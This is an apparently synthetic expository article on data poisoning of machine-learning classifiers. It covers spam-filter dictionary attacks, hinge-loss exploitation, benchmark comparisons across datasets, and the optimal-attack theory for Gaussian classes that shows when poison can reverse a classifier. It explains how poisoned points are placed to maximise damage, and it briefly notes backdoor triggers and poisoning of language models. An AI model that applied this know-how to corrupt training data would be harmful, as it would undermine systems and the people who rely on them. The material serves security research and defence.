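# Why data poisoning succeeds on some learning tasks and fails on others

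## What is data poisoning, and how is a dataset's vulnerability measured?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters examples in a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Anyone who can send an email, post a review or publish a web page can contribute to some training set, so attackers often don't need to break into anything. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recounts more than a decade of research on these attacks, which now covers classical learning algorithms, deep networks and large language models.

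The damage from poisoning depends heavily on the task. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the strongest known attacks against linear classifiers, adding three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. On Enron, a set of emails labeled as spam or legitimate, the share of test emails misclassified rose from 2.9% to 34.8%. On images of handwritten sixes and nines, the error rate rose from 0.3% to 3.0%, although the learning algorithm and attack methods were the same. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) had already observed in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that "defensibility is very dataset-dependent". To find which properties of a task explain the difference, we need to define precisely what the attacker may do and how to measure the damage.

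### Poisoning a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues gave one of the first clear demonstrations of data poisoning in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and how often in legitimate mail. If an organisation retrains such a filter every week on its incoming mail, an attacker can add training data by sending it email. The attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary words. These messages enter the training set labelled as spam, so the retrained filter associates the ordinary words with spam.

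Suppose a training set holds 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a certain word occurs in one spam message and 20 legitimate ones. The SpamBayes formula gives the word a raw spam score of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, it will occur in 2% of the spam and 0.4% of the legitimate mail, and its score will rise to 0.83.

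Nelson and colleagues put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words into each attack message. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by using the filter. The attack messages were only about 1% of the training set, but they made up a much larger share of its words. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail together. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists several large-scale real-world attempts, around 2016, to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails.

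The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, meaning that it aims to raise the model's error on all test data. NIST calls this availability poisoning because the attacker wants to make the model useless. A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen test example. For instance, a company bidding for a contract might poison the client's filter so that a rival's offer never reaches the inbox. A subpopulation attack aims to cause errors on a defined group of inputs. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* gives the example of malware authors who want their own type of malware to pass as benign. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch on an image. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) points out that the attacker then needs access to the trained model's input as well as to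 the training data.

### Linear classifiers and the hinge loss

Most of the exact results on why tasks differ concern indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers. A linear classifier represents an input as a list of numbers x, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b (the bias), and predicts class +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. In a spam filter, the numbers might be word counts, with positive weights for words that suggest spam. The inputs whose total is zero form the decision boundary. These simple models are still used for malware detection and recommendation, and engineers often train one on top of a large pretrained network.

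Training means choosing the weights w and the bias b. Counting mistakes gives a poor guide for that choice, since the count does not change when the boundary moves a little without crossing a point. Learning algorithms therefore minimise a smoother substitute. A common one is the hinge loss, which for an input x with true label y (either +1 or −1) is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

A point on the correct side with a score of 2 has a loss of 0. A point on the correct side with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.6, because it lies too close to the boundary. A point on the wrong side with a score of 3 has a loss of 4, and this loss grows without limit as the point moves further into the wrong side. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to minimize the hinge loss plus a small penalty on large weights.

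An attacker can exploit this unlimited growth. Suppose the clean training set has four points on a line: −2 and −1 in class −1, and 1 and 2 in class +1. The classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 has zero loss on all four points, and its boundary is at 0. It has the smallest weight of any classifier with zero loss, so training with even a tiny weight penalty selects it.

If we add one point at x = 3 with the wrong label, −1, its loss under the old classifier is 4. Retraining on all five points gives w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, which has the smallest possible total loss, 3.33. The boundary moves from 0 to 0.5, and all four clean points stay on their correct sides. If the mislabelled point is at x = 10 instead, its loss under the old classifier is 11. A model that outputs −1 for every input (w = 0, b = −1) has a total loss of 4, two for each of the clean points in class +1. No other choice of w and b has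 a smaller loss, so training produces this model, which gets half of the clean points wrong.

The change comes at x = 4. If the domain had limited inputs to between −3 and 3, one mislabelled point at the edge of that range would have caused no error.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, tested this kind of attack on real images. They trained a linear SVM on 100 images of two handwritten digits, copied a training image, gave it the wrong label, and then repeatedly adjusted its pixels in the direction that most increased the loss. In the runs they show, this single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. They also noted that for a linear SVM the attacker's gain can grow without limit as the point moves away from the training data, so they had to stop the search once the point was too far away. Any study of such attacks has to set a similar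 limit.

### The rules of the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues describe poisoning as a game between an attacker and a victim, and Suya and colleagues use nearly the same rules:

1. A clean training set of n examples comes from the ordinary source of data.
2. The attacker adds at most εn poisoned points, each with a label of the attacker's choice. Every point must belong to the constraint set C, the set of all points that the attacker is allowed to inject.
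3. The victim trains on the clean and poisoned points together and keeps the model with the smallest loss on the union.

The attacker's score is the model's error on fresh clean data. The poisoning ratio is ε, so ε = 3% allows 30 poisoned points for a training set of 1,000.

The attacker in this game is assumed to know the clean data, the learning algorithm and the loss. Steinhardt and colleagues defend this generous assumption on the grounds that security should not rest on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details of a system. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, also let the attacker see the test set. Lu and colleagues object that test data are often proprietary, and they study an attacker without access to them. The generous assumption is useful for comparing tasks because every dataset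 faces an equally well-informed attacker, so differences in the attacker's knowledge cannot explain differences in the damage.

The attacker may add data points but not change or delete existing ones. This assumption fits systems that constantly collect new reviews, messages or insurance claims, where an outsider can contribute data but would have to break in to edit stored data.

The constraint set differs by domain. A normalised pixel must lie between 0 and 1, while a word count can be any whole number from zero upwards. Koh and colleagues imposed no limits on the inputs for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images that a neural network has already converted into lists of features. Suya and colleagues were stricter with Dogfish and Enron, restricting each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the clean data.

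Even that box leaves the attacker a lot of room in the Enron email data, which has 5,116 word features, each with its own range. A poisoned email may contain every word as often as the clean email that used it most, which no genuine email does. The limits on pixels are much tighter, because ordinary images reach the maximum value wherever there is ink, whereas the maximum for a word count may come from a single message. The attacker's room also has to be judged against the distance between the two classes, and Suya and colleagues express that comparison as a ratio called Sep/Size.

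A defender can shrink the constraint set C by discarding suspicious points before training. Suya and colleagues leave such defences out of their main comparison, so that C reflects only the application. Even then, "the vulnerability of a dataset" is shorthand, because the damage depends on the data, the learning algorithm and C together. A different C can change the result for the same emails.

Studies also differ in how they calculate the proportion of poisoned data. Koh, Suya, Lu and their colleagues all divide the number of poisoned points by the number of clean ones. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defending against backdoors, divides by the size of the whole training set, including the poisoned points. The difference is small at low ratios, where 3% by the first definition is 2.9% by the second. But 30 poisoned points per hundred clean ones is 30% by the first definition and 23% by the second.

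### Measuring the damage

Three numbers describe the outcome of an indiscriminate attack. The base error is the test error of the clean model, which is trained without poison. The final error is the test error after poisoning. The error increase is the final error minus the base error, in percentage points.

Final error and error increase can rank two datasets in opposite orders, as in two invented cases that both have a poisoning ratio of 3%.

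| Invented dataset | Base error | Final error | Error increase | Final error ÷ base error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 22% | 2 points | 1.1 |
| B | 1% | 13% | 12 points | 13 |

A has the higher final error, but it was already a hard task before the attack. The poison added only two mistakes per hundred predictions on A, compared with twelve on B. Final error is needed to decide whether to rely on the model at all, while the increase in error isolates the attacker's effect and is the measure Suya and colleagues use. Some real tasks resemble A. On the census dataset Adult, for example, even the clean model makes many mistakes.

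An attack is usually considered effective if it increases the error by more than the poisoning ratio. With three poisoned points per hundred clean ones, it must cause more than three extra mistakes per hundred test inputs. The attack on Enron increased the error by 31.9 points, well above this threshold, while the attack on the sixes and nines increased it by 2.7 points, just below it. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the difference between 2.7 and 3 matters little, but the gap between the two attacks is large regardless of the threshold.

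The claim that digit classifiers resist poisoning depends on measuring damage by subtraction, as the number of added mistakes per hundred predictions. Suya and colleagues mention that the increase relative to the base error might matter more in security-critical applications, but they leave that measure for later work. In their results, poisoning multiplies the error on Enron by 12 and the error on the sixes and nines by 10, so the two look about equally vulnerable by that measure. For a bank that reads digits on cheques and has planned for three misreadings per thousand, thirty per thousand could be a serious failure. Explanations of why digit classifiers resist poisoning therefore explain only why poisoning adds few mistakes per hundred predictions.

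Overall error can miss the effect of some attacks, because a model can fail on one person's email while its overall error barely changes. For targeted attacks and backdoors, researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* measures how much poison is needed to attack a chosen group. The attacker keeps adding points until the model misclassifies at least half of the group, and the difficulty of the attack is the number of added points divided by the number of clean ones. Unlike with error increase, a higher value on this scale means less vulnerability.

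All of these figures come from particular attacks. Finding the most harmful set of poisoned points is too hard on a real dataset, so researchers run several approximate methods and report the worst result. The measured error increase is therefore a lower bound on what an ideal attacker could achieve under the same rules. A low value may mean that the task resists poisoning, or that nobody has yet found a more effective attack.

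## How much does the damage vary between datasets?

Earlier evaluations made it difficult to compare datasets under equal conditions. Some used a very small sample of one dataset, some injected points that could not occur as real inputs, and others covered few datasets or models. To make a fairer comparison, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks against two linear classifiers, a linear SVM and logistic regression, with a poisoning ratio of 3% and no defences.

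### Four ways to choose the poisoned points

The influence attack builds on Biggio and colleagues' method of shifting mislabelled points in the direction that most raises the test loss. The attacker finds that direction by estimating how a small shift of a point would change the trained weights, and how that change would affect the test loss.

The other three attacks start from a bad model that the attacker wants the victim to learn. In the KKT attack, the attacker looks for points that make this target model the best fit to the clean and poisoned data together. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at such a best fit and require the pull of the poisoned points on the weights to cancel the pull of the clean ones. In the min-max attack, the attacker trains a model gradually and keeps adding the point with the highest loss under the current model, choosing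 only from allowed points that have low loss under the target model. The model-targeted attack, which Suya and other co-authors published in 2021, adds points that bring the retrained model closer and closer to the target.

A useful target model makes many mistakes on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. If it fit the clean data poorly, adding 3% poison could not make it the best fit. Attackers find candidates by training models on data with some labels flipped. Suya and colleagues produced targets with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept whichever led to the most damage.

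Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs only two distinct poisoned points, one in each class, against either of these classifiers. Copies of two such points can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could produce, apart from rounding. The proof assumes that any point between two allowed points of a class is also allowed.

### The benchmark results

The three digit tasks come from MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Suya and colleagues made Filtered Enron by removing the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean SVM's decision boundary. The table gives base errors in per cent and error increases in percentage points.

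| Dataset | What the classifier must tell apart | Base error, SVM | Error increase, SVM | Error increase, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | Handwritten ones and sevens | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST 6–9 | Handwritten sixes and nines | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Adult | People with high and low incomes, from census records | 21.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST 4–9 | Handwritten fours and nines | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
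| Dogfish | Images of dogs and fish, as 2,048 features from a neural network | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews, as word counts | 11.9 | 19.1 (with defences) | – |
| Enron | Spam and legitimate emails, as word counts | 2.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Filtered Enron | The same, without the borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

Suya and colleagues took the IMDB figure from an experiment by Koh and colleagues, since IMDB, with 25,000 training reviews and 89,527 word features, was too large for them to run the attacks themselves. In that experiment, a defense removed the most suspicious 5% of each class before training, so the attack would probably have done more damage to an undefended model. The exact number is also uncertain, because the 2018 version of Koh and colleagues' paper reports a rise from 11.9% to 29.2%, which is 17.3 points rather than 19.1.

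The attacks mostly did similar damage to the same dataset when Suya and colleagues also ran them on MNIST 1–7, Dogfish and Enron at nine poisoning ratios between 0.1% and 3%. Koh and colleagues had found similar results on a defended Enron model, where the influence, KKT and min-max attacks raised the error to 18.3%, 22.5% and 23.7%. The choice of classifier mattered even less, since the two columns of error increases never differ by more than 1.2 points. But the SVM's error increase varies almost fourteenfold between datasets, from 2.4 to 33.1 points.

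The base error does not predict this damage. Adult has by far the highest base error and one of the smallest increases, while Filtered Enron has the lowest base error and the largest increase. The clean SVM makes two or three mistakes per thousand both on Filtered Enron and on distinguishing sixes from nines, yet the poison adds 331 mistakes per thousand on the emails and 27 on the digits.

Most of the Enron emails that the poisoned model gets wrong must have been outside the 3% nearest the clean model's boundary. Removing that 3% to make Filtered Enron eliminated almost all of the clean model's mistakes, but the attack did slightly more damage than before. Enron's weakness therefore isn't mainly due to emails that the clean model could barely classify.

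### Why the Dogfish figure is uncertain

The attacker knew the test set, as in Koh and colleagues' experiments, and this distorted the result on Dogfish. With 3% poison, the SVM misclassified 31.8% of the test images but only 6.5% of the clean training images. Even with 0.1% poison, or about two poisoned images for 1,800 clean ones, the test error rose from 0.8% to 9.5%, while the training error rose from 0.1% to 0.8%.

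Dogfish has more features than training images, so many settings of the weights fit the training images almost perfectly but classify other images differently. An attacker who knows the 600 test images can push the model towards weights that misclassify those images in particular. The poisoned model would probably do better on new pictures of dogs and fish, so the test error overstates the damage. The training error probably understates it, because the model was fitted to the training images.

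Suya and colleagues' main Dogfish result, a final error of 8.7%, includes errors on both the training and test data. The 8.7% is only a rough figure. Pooling the two error rates over the 1,800 training images and 600 test images would give about 12.8%. On the test images alone, the error would increase by 31.0 points, and Dogfish would look nearly as vulnerable as Enron.

Overfitting does not seem to explain the damage on Enron, even though the dataset has 5,116 word features and, in Koh and colleagues' version, only 4,137 training emails. Koh and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty limits how closely a model can fit individual examples, so it should have weakened an attack that relied on overfitting. But when the victim filtered out points far from their class average, the error on Enron generally rose with the penalty. A heavily penalised model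 has trouble fitting the poisoned and clean points at once, so it fits the clean ones worse.

### The same spread on other datasets

A newer experiment by Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), reported in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, found that the damage differed greatly across eight other datasets. They fixed the labels of the poisoned points in advance, half in each class, and searched for the most harmful features. Their attacker tried to raise the loss on the clean training data and had no access to the test data, so the kind of overfitting seen on Dogfish cannot have inflated the results.

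At a poisoning ratio of 5%, accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Biopsy, a set of breast cancer samples. It fell by 3.5 points on a set of orange juice purchases, 13.2 on genuine and forged banknotes, and 26.0 on Spambase, another collection of emails. Spam filtering was the most vulnerable task in both studies, although they used different emails, features and attacks.

The ranking of datasets by damage depends partly on the size of the attack, so a dataset that looks robust at one poisoning ratio may be fragile at a slightly higher one. On a set of glass fragments, raising the ratio from 5% to 10%, or from three poisoned samples to six, increased the accuracy loss from 1.5 to 12.7 points. On Spambase, nearly all the damage occurred at 5%, and quadrupling the poison added less than one point. On the banknotes, the damage kept growing, reaching 28.7 points at 20%.

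A small loss of accuracy can also mean that the clean model had little accuracy to lose. On Smarket, where the task is to predict whether the US stock market will rise or fall, the clean model was right 51.2% of the time, and 5% poison lowered its accuracy by 1.2 points. We can learn almost nothing about robustness from this drop. On Adult, by contrast, the clean model had an error of 21.5%, so it could lose more than 28 points of accuracy before it did no better than a coin toss.

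Costa and colleagues suggested several possible causes for these differences, including how far the clean model's scores lie from the boundary and how strongly the allowed points can pull on the weights, but they did not measure these causes or derive a general rule. They also warned that the comparison depends on feature scaling and the weight penalty. They gave every model the same penalty, which has less effect with a larger training set, so some of the variation may come from the training procedure.

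### Robust datasets or weak attacks?

A crude attack can hide differences between datasets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer gave random wrong labels to 5% of the training images. A linear SVM lost 2.75 points of accuracy on all ten MNIST digits and 5.15 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Logistic regression reversed the order, losing 2.4 points on the digits and 1.9 on the clothes. We can infer little from either result about what a skilled attacker could do to these datasets.

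The four attacks in the main comparison are much stronger, but *What Distributions are Robust to Poisoning Attacks?* (Suya, 2023) raises the same doubt about their small effect on MNIST 1–7. All four do little damage there, which suggests that the dataset really is robust. However, three of them use target models from the same label-flipping procedure, so those three could all miss the same more damaging attack. On Enron, several of the attacks were clearly not optimal, because they did less damage with more poison, which never happens with an optimal attack.

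Suya and colleagues also calculated approximate upper limits on the final error that any attack could cause at a ratio of 3%. For MNIST 1–7, the limit is 20.1%, while the best known attack reached 3.6%. For Dogfish, the limit is 34.9%, while the best known attack reached 8.7%. They suspect that the true maximum is well below these limits, because the calculation uses the hinge loss instead of the number of mistakes and so exaggerates the damage. Still, the limit for MNIST 1–7 does not rule out an attack several times as harmful as any they found.

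More computing power has not closed such gaps. Costa and colleagues gave an optimisation program an hour for each of 128 runs, and it never proved that it had found the strongest attack, but it produced upper limits on the loss that an attack could cause on the clean training data. For Spambase at a ratio of 5%, the tightest limit was only 6% above the loss from the best attack found, but for Biopsy it was 62% above. The best attack found on Spambase, the most vulnerable dataset, was therefore close to the strongest possible, but a much stronger one could still exist for Biopsy, which had looked robust.

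*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) reports provably optimal attacks on an artificial dataset of 100 points in two dimensions. Even with so few points, the solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. The digit tasks are far larger, so the optimal attacks on them remain unknown.

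## What does the strongest attack do when the classes are Gaussian?

The optimal attack is unknown for the digit and email datasets, but we can work it out exactly for very simple data. Suya and colleagues did this for two classes that each follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). In their model, poison can either move the decision boundary a little, which causes few errors at a 3% poisoning ratio, or reverse the classifier's predictions, which makes most of them wrong.

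### Defining the optimal attack

An attack is optimal if no other attack under the same rules causes a higher error. Suya and colleagues give two versions of this definition. In the finite-sample version, the attacker starts from a particular clean training set, and the optimal poisoned set is the one that produces the model with the highest error on fresh clean data.

This version describes a real attack, but the answer depends on which examples happen to be in the training set and is very hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers a simpler problem, in which the attacker can only change labels and wants to change one prediction. Even then, finding a dataset's exact robustness is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

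The distributional version replaces the training set with the source of the data. Poison becomes a probability distribution over the allowed points, with a poisoning ratio δ that may be anything up to ε. The victim chooses the model h that minimises

L(h; clean) + δ · L(h; poison),

where L is the average loss. The attacker chooses δ and the poison distribution to make that model's error as high as possible. Sampling noise drops out of the problem, which makes an exact solution possible.

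Theorem 4.3 of Suya and colleagues connects the two versions. For a large enough clean training set, the errors caused by the two optimal attacks differ, with high probability, by at most

2ρ√(e/c).

The term e limits the gap between a model's average loss on the sample and on the whole distribution, ρ limits how fast the error can change as the weights change, and c measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. For a bounded hinge loss, e typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it takes about 16 times as much data to halve the theorem's limit. The theorem requires c to be above zero, which a penalty on large weights guarantees. The Gaussian calculation below has no such penalty, so the theorem does not strictly cover it, and it has to be checked by simulation.

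By Theorem 4.5, the optimal attack can always use its full budget, provided that the constraint set contains all the clean data. Suppose the most harmful attack needs only 1% poison, but the attacker may add 3%. The attacker can draw the other 2% from the existing mixture of clean and poisoned data. This multiplies every model's total loss by the same factor, so training still selects the same model. The condition on the constraint set usually holds without defences but can fail when a filter also rejects some genuine points. A second condition, which covers some of those cases, requires a convex class of models and, for every model, some allowed poison that leaves it unchanged.

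This is why the attacks on Enron that weakened at higher poisoning ratios cannot have been optimal. But an attack's effect growing steadily with the budget is little evidence that the attack is optimal, since a weak attack's effect can grow this way too.

### Two bell curves on a line

In the Gaussian model, each input is a single number x. Half of the clean points belong to class −1 and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean γ1. The other half belong to class +1 and follow a Gaussian distribution with a larger mean γ2. Both distributions have standard deviation σ. The attacker may place points anywhere between −u and u, with either label.

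The victim predicts the sign of wx + b and minimises the average hinge loss. Suya and colleagues allow only two weights, w = 1 and w = −1, while the bias b can take any value. The classifier predicts class +1 to the right of its boundary when w = 1, which is the correct side, and to the left when w = −1. Suya and colleagues also assume that the midpoint between the classes lies at least one unit inside the attacker's range.

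For a classifier with w = 1, the error is

½Φ((b + γ1)/σ) + ½Φ((−b − γ2)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The clean model puts its boundary halfway between the means. If the means are −1 and 1 and σ is 1, its error is Φ(−1), or 15.87%.

### How far can poison move the boundary?

Suppose for now that w stays at 1, so that training only chooses b. Raising b slightly then changes each point's hinge loss at a rate of 1, −1 or 0. A mislabelled point at x = 50 therefore pushes the boundary no harder than one at x = 5, even though its loss is much larger.

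The clean data resist the push. Suya and colleagues describe this resistance with the function

g(b) = ½Φ((b + γ1 + 1)/σ) − ½Φ((−b − γ2 + 1)/σ).

The first term is the share of clean data that belongs to class −1 and has nonzero loss, either because the classifier misclassifies the point or because the point lies less than one unit from the boundary. The second term is the corresponding share for class +1. The two groups push in opposite directions and balance in the clean model, where g(b) = 0.

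Poison with a total weight of ε can upset this balance by at most ε, so training must settle on a bias for which g(b) lies between −ε and ε. The largest possible shift of the boundary is therefore

s = max{g⁻¹(ε) − g⁻¹(0), g⁻¹(0) − g⁻¹(−ε)},

where g⁻¹(ε) is the bias at which g equals ε. To achieve this shift, the attacker puts all the poison at one end of the range. Points at u with the label −1 push the boundary to the right, and points at −u with the label +1 push it to the left. In this balanced model, both directions give the same shift.

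The same reasoning shows why the attacker never needs any other locations. The attacker can take any set of poisoned points and move those that push right to u with the label −1, and those that push left to −u with the label +1. If some points push in neither direction, the attacker can split them equally between the two ends. The total push stays the same, so the boundary does not move, but no point's loss goes down and most go up. Moving poison to the ends therefore has no downside for the attacker, and the extra loss helps to reverse the classifier.

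For means of −1 and 1 with σ = 1, the function simplifies to g(b) = Φ(b) − ½. With 3% poison, the attack can move the boundary as far as b = 0.075, where Φ(b) = 0.53. One class's error rate then rises from 15.87% to 17.8%, but the other's falls to 14.1%. The overall error is 15.93%, an increase of less than 0.1 percentage points. The clean boundary minimizes the overall error, and the error curve is flat at its minimum, so a small shift in either direction raises the error very little.

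### When do the predictions reverse?

A poisoned point at the end of the range has a huge loss under the correct classifier and none under the reversed one. The reversed classifier gets most of the clean data wrong, so training would never choose it without poison. But if the poison lies far enough out, its loss under the correct classifier exceeds the reversed classifier's total loss on the clean data, and training chooses the reversed classifier.

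In the example, the best classifier with w = 1 has an average clean loss of 0.399, and the best one with w = −1 has 2.008. Poison must make up the difference of 1.610. Each poisoned point at an end has a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier with its boundary at 0, and there are three such points per hundred clean ones. The weight therefore flips when

0.03(1 + u) ≥ 1.610,

or when u is at least 52.7. The attacker now puts half of the poison at each end, so that the classifier cannot reduce its loss by moving the boundary. With all the poison at one end, the required distance would grow by less than 0.1.

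The same comparison works for any pair of means −m and m. The average clean loss is f(1 − m) for the correct classifier and f(1 + m) for the reversed one, with

f(t) = tΦ(t/σ) + σφ(t/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The flip condition is then

ε(1 + u) ≥ f(1 + m) − f(1 − m).

If the classes are not centred on zero, the correct classifier's boundary lies closer to one end of the range than to the other. Suya and colleagues' general condition accounts for this with

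Δ(s) = L(h₁) − L(h₋₁) + ε(1 + u) − s · g⁻¹(s).

Here s is a possible value of g between −ε and ε, not the boundary shift s above. L(h₁) is the clean loss of the correct classifier with bias g⁻¹(s), and L(h₋₁) is the lowest clean loss of any reversed classifier. A flip is possible if Δ(s) ≥ 0 for some s in that range. The best s for the attacker is the one that brings the bias closest to zero.

Theorem 5.3 combines the two cases. Under the optimal attack, the error is

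- Φ((γ2 − γ1)/(2σ)) if a flip is possible;
- ½Φ((γ1 − γ2 + 2s)/(2σ)) + ½Φ((γ1 − γ2 − 2s)/(2σ)) otherwise, with s again the largest shift of the boundary.

The first expression equals one minus the base error, so a flip does the most harm to the classifier with the lowest base error. Both routes get easier as the budget ε grows, because the range of possible boundaries widens and the distance needed for a flip shrinks.

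### Three worked cases

The table applies these formulas to three pairs of classes with 3% poison. Its last column gives Sep/Size at the point where the flip becomes possible. Sep/Size is the distance between the class means divided by the width of the attacker's range, so here it is m/u.

| Means | σ | Base error | Boundary shift without a flip | Error without a flip | u needed for a flip | Error after a flip | Sep/Size at the flip |
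|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 15.87% | 0.075 | 15.93% | 52.7 | 84.1% | 0.019 |
| −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 2.28% | 0.038 | 2.31% | 59.0 | 97.7% | 0.017 |
| −3 and 3 | 1 | 0.135% | 0.496 | 0.32% | 132.1 | 99.9% | 0.023 |

The damage jumps suddenly as the attacker's reach grows. In the first case, an attacker who can reach x = 52 raises the error by less than a tenth of a point, while one who can reach x = 53 makes 84% of the predictions wrong. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) finds a similar jump for models that keep learning from a stream of data. When the data arrives in very large batches, accuracy drops abruptly at a certain attack strength.

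Separation protects the third pair mainly by making a flip harder. As long as no flip occurs, poison moves the boundary more than six times as far as in the first pair, and the error rises by 0.18 points rather than 0.07. This follows from the function g. The boundary stops moving when enough clean points have started or stopped incurring loss to balance the poison. In the first pair, the loss begins exactly at the class means, where the data are densest, so a tiny shift is enough. In the third, it begins two standard deviations from the means, where the data are sparse, so the boundary must move farther.

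Suya and colleagues summarise their theorem as showing that a task is more robust when the ratio of separation to standard deviation is larger. This is true of the final error and generally true of the difficulty of a flip, but not always of the error increase, which also depends on the absolute scale. Means of −2 and 2 with σ = 1 have the same ratio as the second case in the table, yet poison adds about 0.08 points of error rather than 0.03. Scale matters because fixing w at 1 or −1 also fixes the width of the zone around the boundary where correctly classified points still have some loss.

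Their simulations show why this distinction is easy to miss. They drew 10,000 training and 10,000 test points from classes with means of −10 and 0, set u to 20, added 3% poison, and varied σ. The final error fell steadily as the classes became better separated relative to σ. The theoretical optimum, an attack built from the theorem, and the best existing attacks all gave similar results, which supports using the theorem for finite samples.

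Most of that fall, though, comes from the task getting easier. For σ values of 5, 2.5 and 1, the theorem gives final errors of 16.0%, 2.7% and 0.27%, but error increases of 0.13, 0.38 and 0.27 percentage points. The increase is largest at σ = 2.5. All three settings are far from a flip, which at σ = 1 would require a u of about 196.

### A rough rule for the flip

For well-separated classes, the flip condition reduces to a simple rule. The correct classifier then has almost no loss on clean data, and the reversed one has an average loss of about 1 + m. The condition becomes

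ε(1 + u) ≥ 1 + m.

When m and u are both large, the 1s in the condition make little difference, and the flip happens once m/u falls below about ε. So well-separated classes flip when Sep/Size is smaller than about the poisoning ratio. Suya and colleagues do not state this rule; it is only an illustration derived here from their condition.

With 3% poison, the rule predicts a flip at a Sep/Size of about 0.03. The cases in the table flip at lower values, 0.017 to 0.023, because the terms the rule drops still matter when the separation is small. For means of −10 and 10 with σ = 1, the exact value is 0.027.

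Under this rule, three poisoned points per hundred can reverse the classifier only if each lies more than about 33 times as far out as the class means. Halving the number of points roughly doubles the required distance. An input domain that extends only a few times the distance between the classes would therefore prevent a reversal at any small poisoning ratio.

### What changes when the weight can take any value?

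Suya and colleagues allowed only weights of 1 and −1, a restriction that real learning algorithms don't have. They imposed it because the general case is harder, and they left that case to future work. For two symmetric classes, however, a short calculation shows when the sign changes.

Suppose the class means are −m and m, and the attacker puts half of the poison at each end, with the wrong labels. By symmetry, the boundary can stay at 0, so only the weight w matters. At w = 0, every point has a loss of 1. A small increase in w lowers the average clean loss at a rate of m and raises the poison's contribution at a rate of εu. The total loss is convex, so its slope at w = 0 shows which side the minimum is on. Training gives a positive weight if εu is less than m, and a negative weight, which reverses the predictions, if εu is greater than m.

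The rough rule is exact in this setting, because the sign changes when Sep/Size falls below ε, whatever the value of σ. The sign also flips at a smaller u than it does with fixed weights. At a 3% ratio, it flips once u exceeds 33.3 rather than 52.7 for means of −1 and 1, and 100 rather than 132 for means of −3 and 3. Theorem 5.3 therefore understates the danger to an ordinary classifier, whose weight can shrink when the poison is distant.

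An attacker who puts all the poison at one end can do serious damage at a slightly smaller u. For means of −1 and 1 with σ = 1, poison at u = 20 raises the error only to 16.1%, but poison at u = 30 raises it to 20%. Just beyond u = 30.3, the weight becomes zero and the model gives every input the same label, so it gets half of the clean data wrong, as in the earlier four-point example.

Suya and colleagues observed the same pattern in simulations with free weights. As u grew, the trained weight shrank, and past a certain point the error kept rising. The attack did more damage when the classes overlapped more. A smaller weight brings the two classes' scores closer together, so a small change in the bias can move the boundary past many clean points.

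In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) fixed a target model, as in the KKT attack, and calculated how much poison an attacker needs to make that model the best fit. Their result for linear classifiers holds for any number of features and weights of any size, as long as the attacker can place points anywhere.

For logistic regression, the minimum poisoning ratio is

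τ = max(w·G/0.28, 0),

where w is the target's list of weights and G is the slope of the average clean loss at those weights. The product w·G measures how fast the clean loss would rise if all the weights grew in proportion. Below the threshold τ, no poison of any kind can produce the target. If the product is negative, any amount of poison is enough, however small.

For the hinge loss, the same formula has 1 in place of 0.28. With class means of −1 and 1 and σ = 1, producing a reversed classifier with w = −1 takes 103 poisoned points per hundred clean ones, while producing one with w = −0.03 takes only three. The two classifiers make the same predictions, because multiplying a score by a positive number does not change its sign. An attacker with a 3% budget can therefore reverse the classifier by aiming for a very small weight. This requires poison at a distance of about 1/0.03, or 33, which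 agrees with the calculation above.

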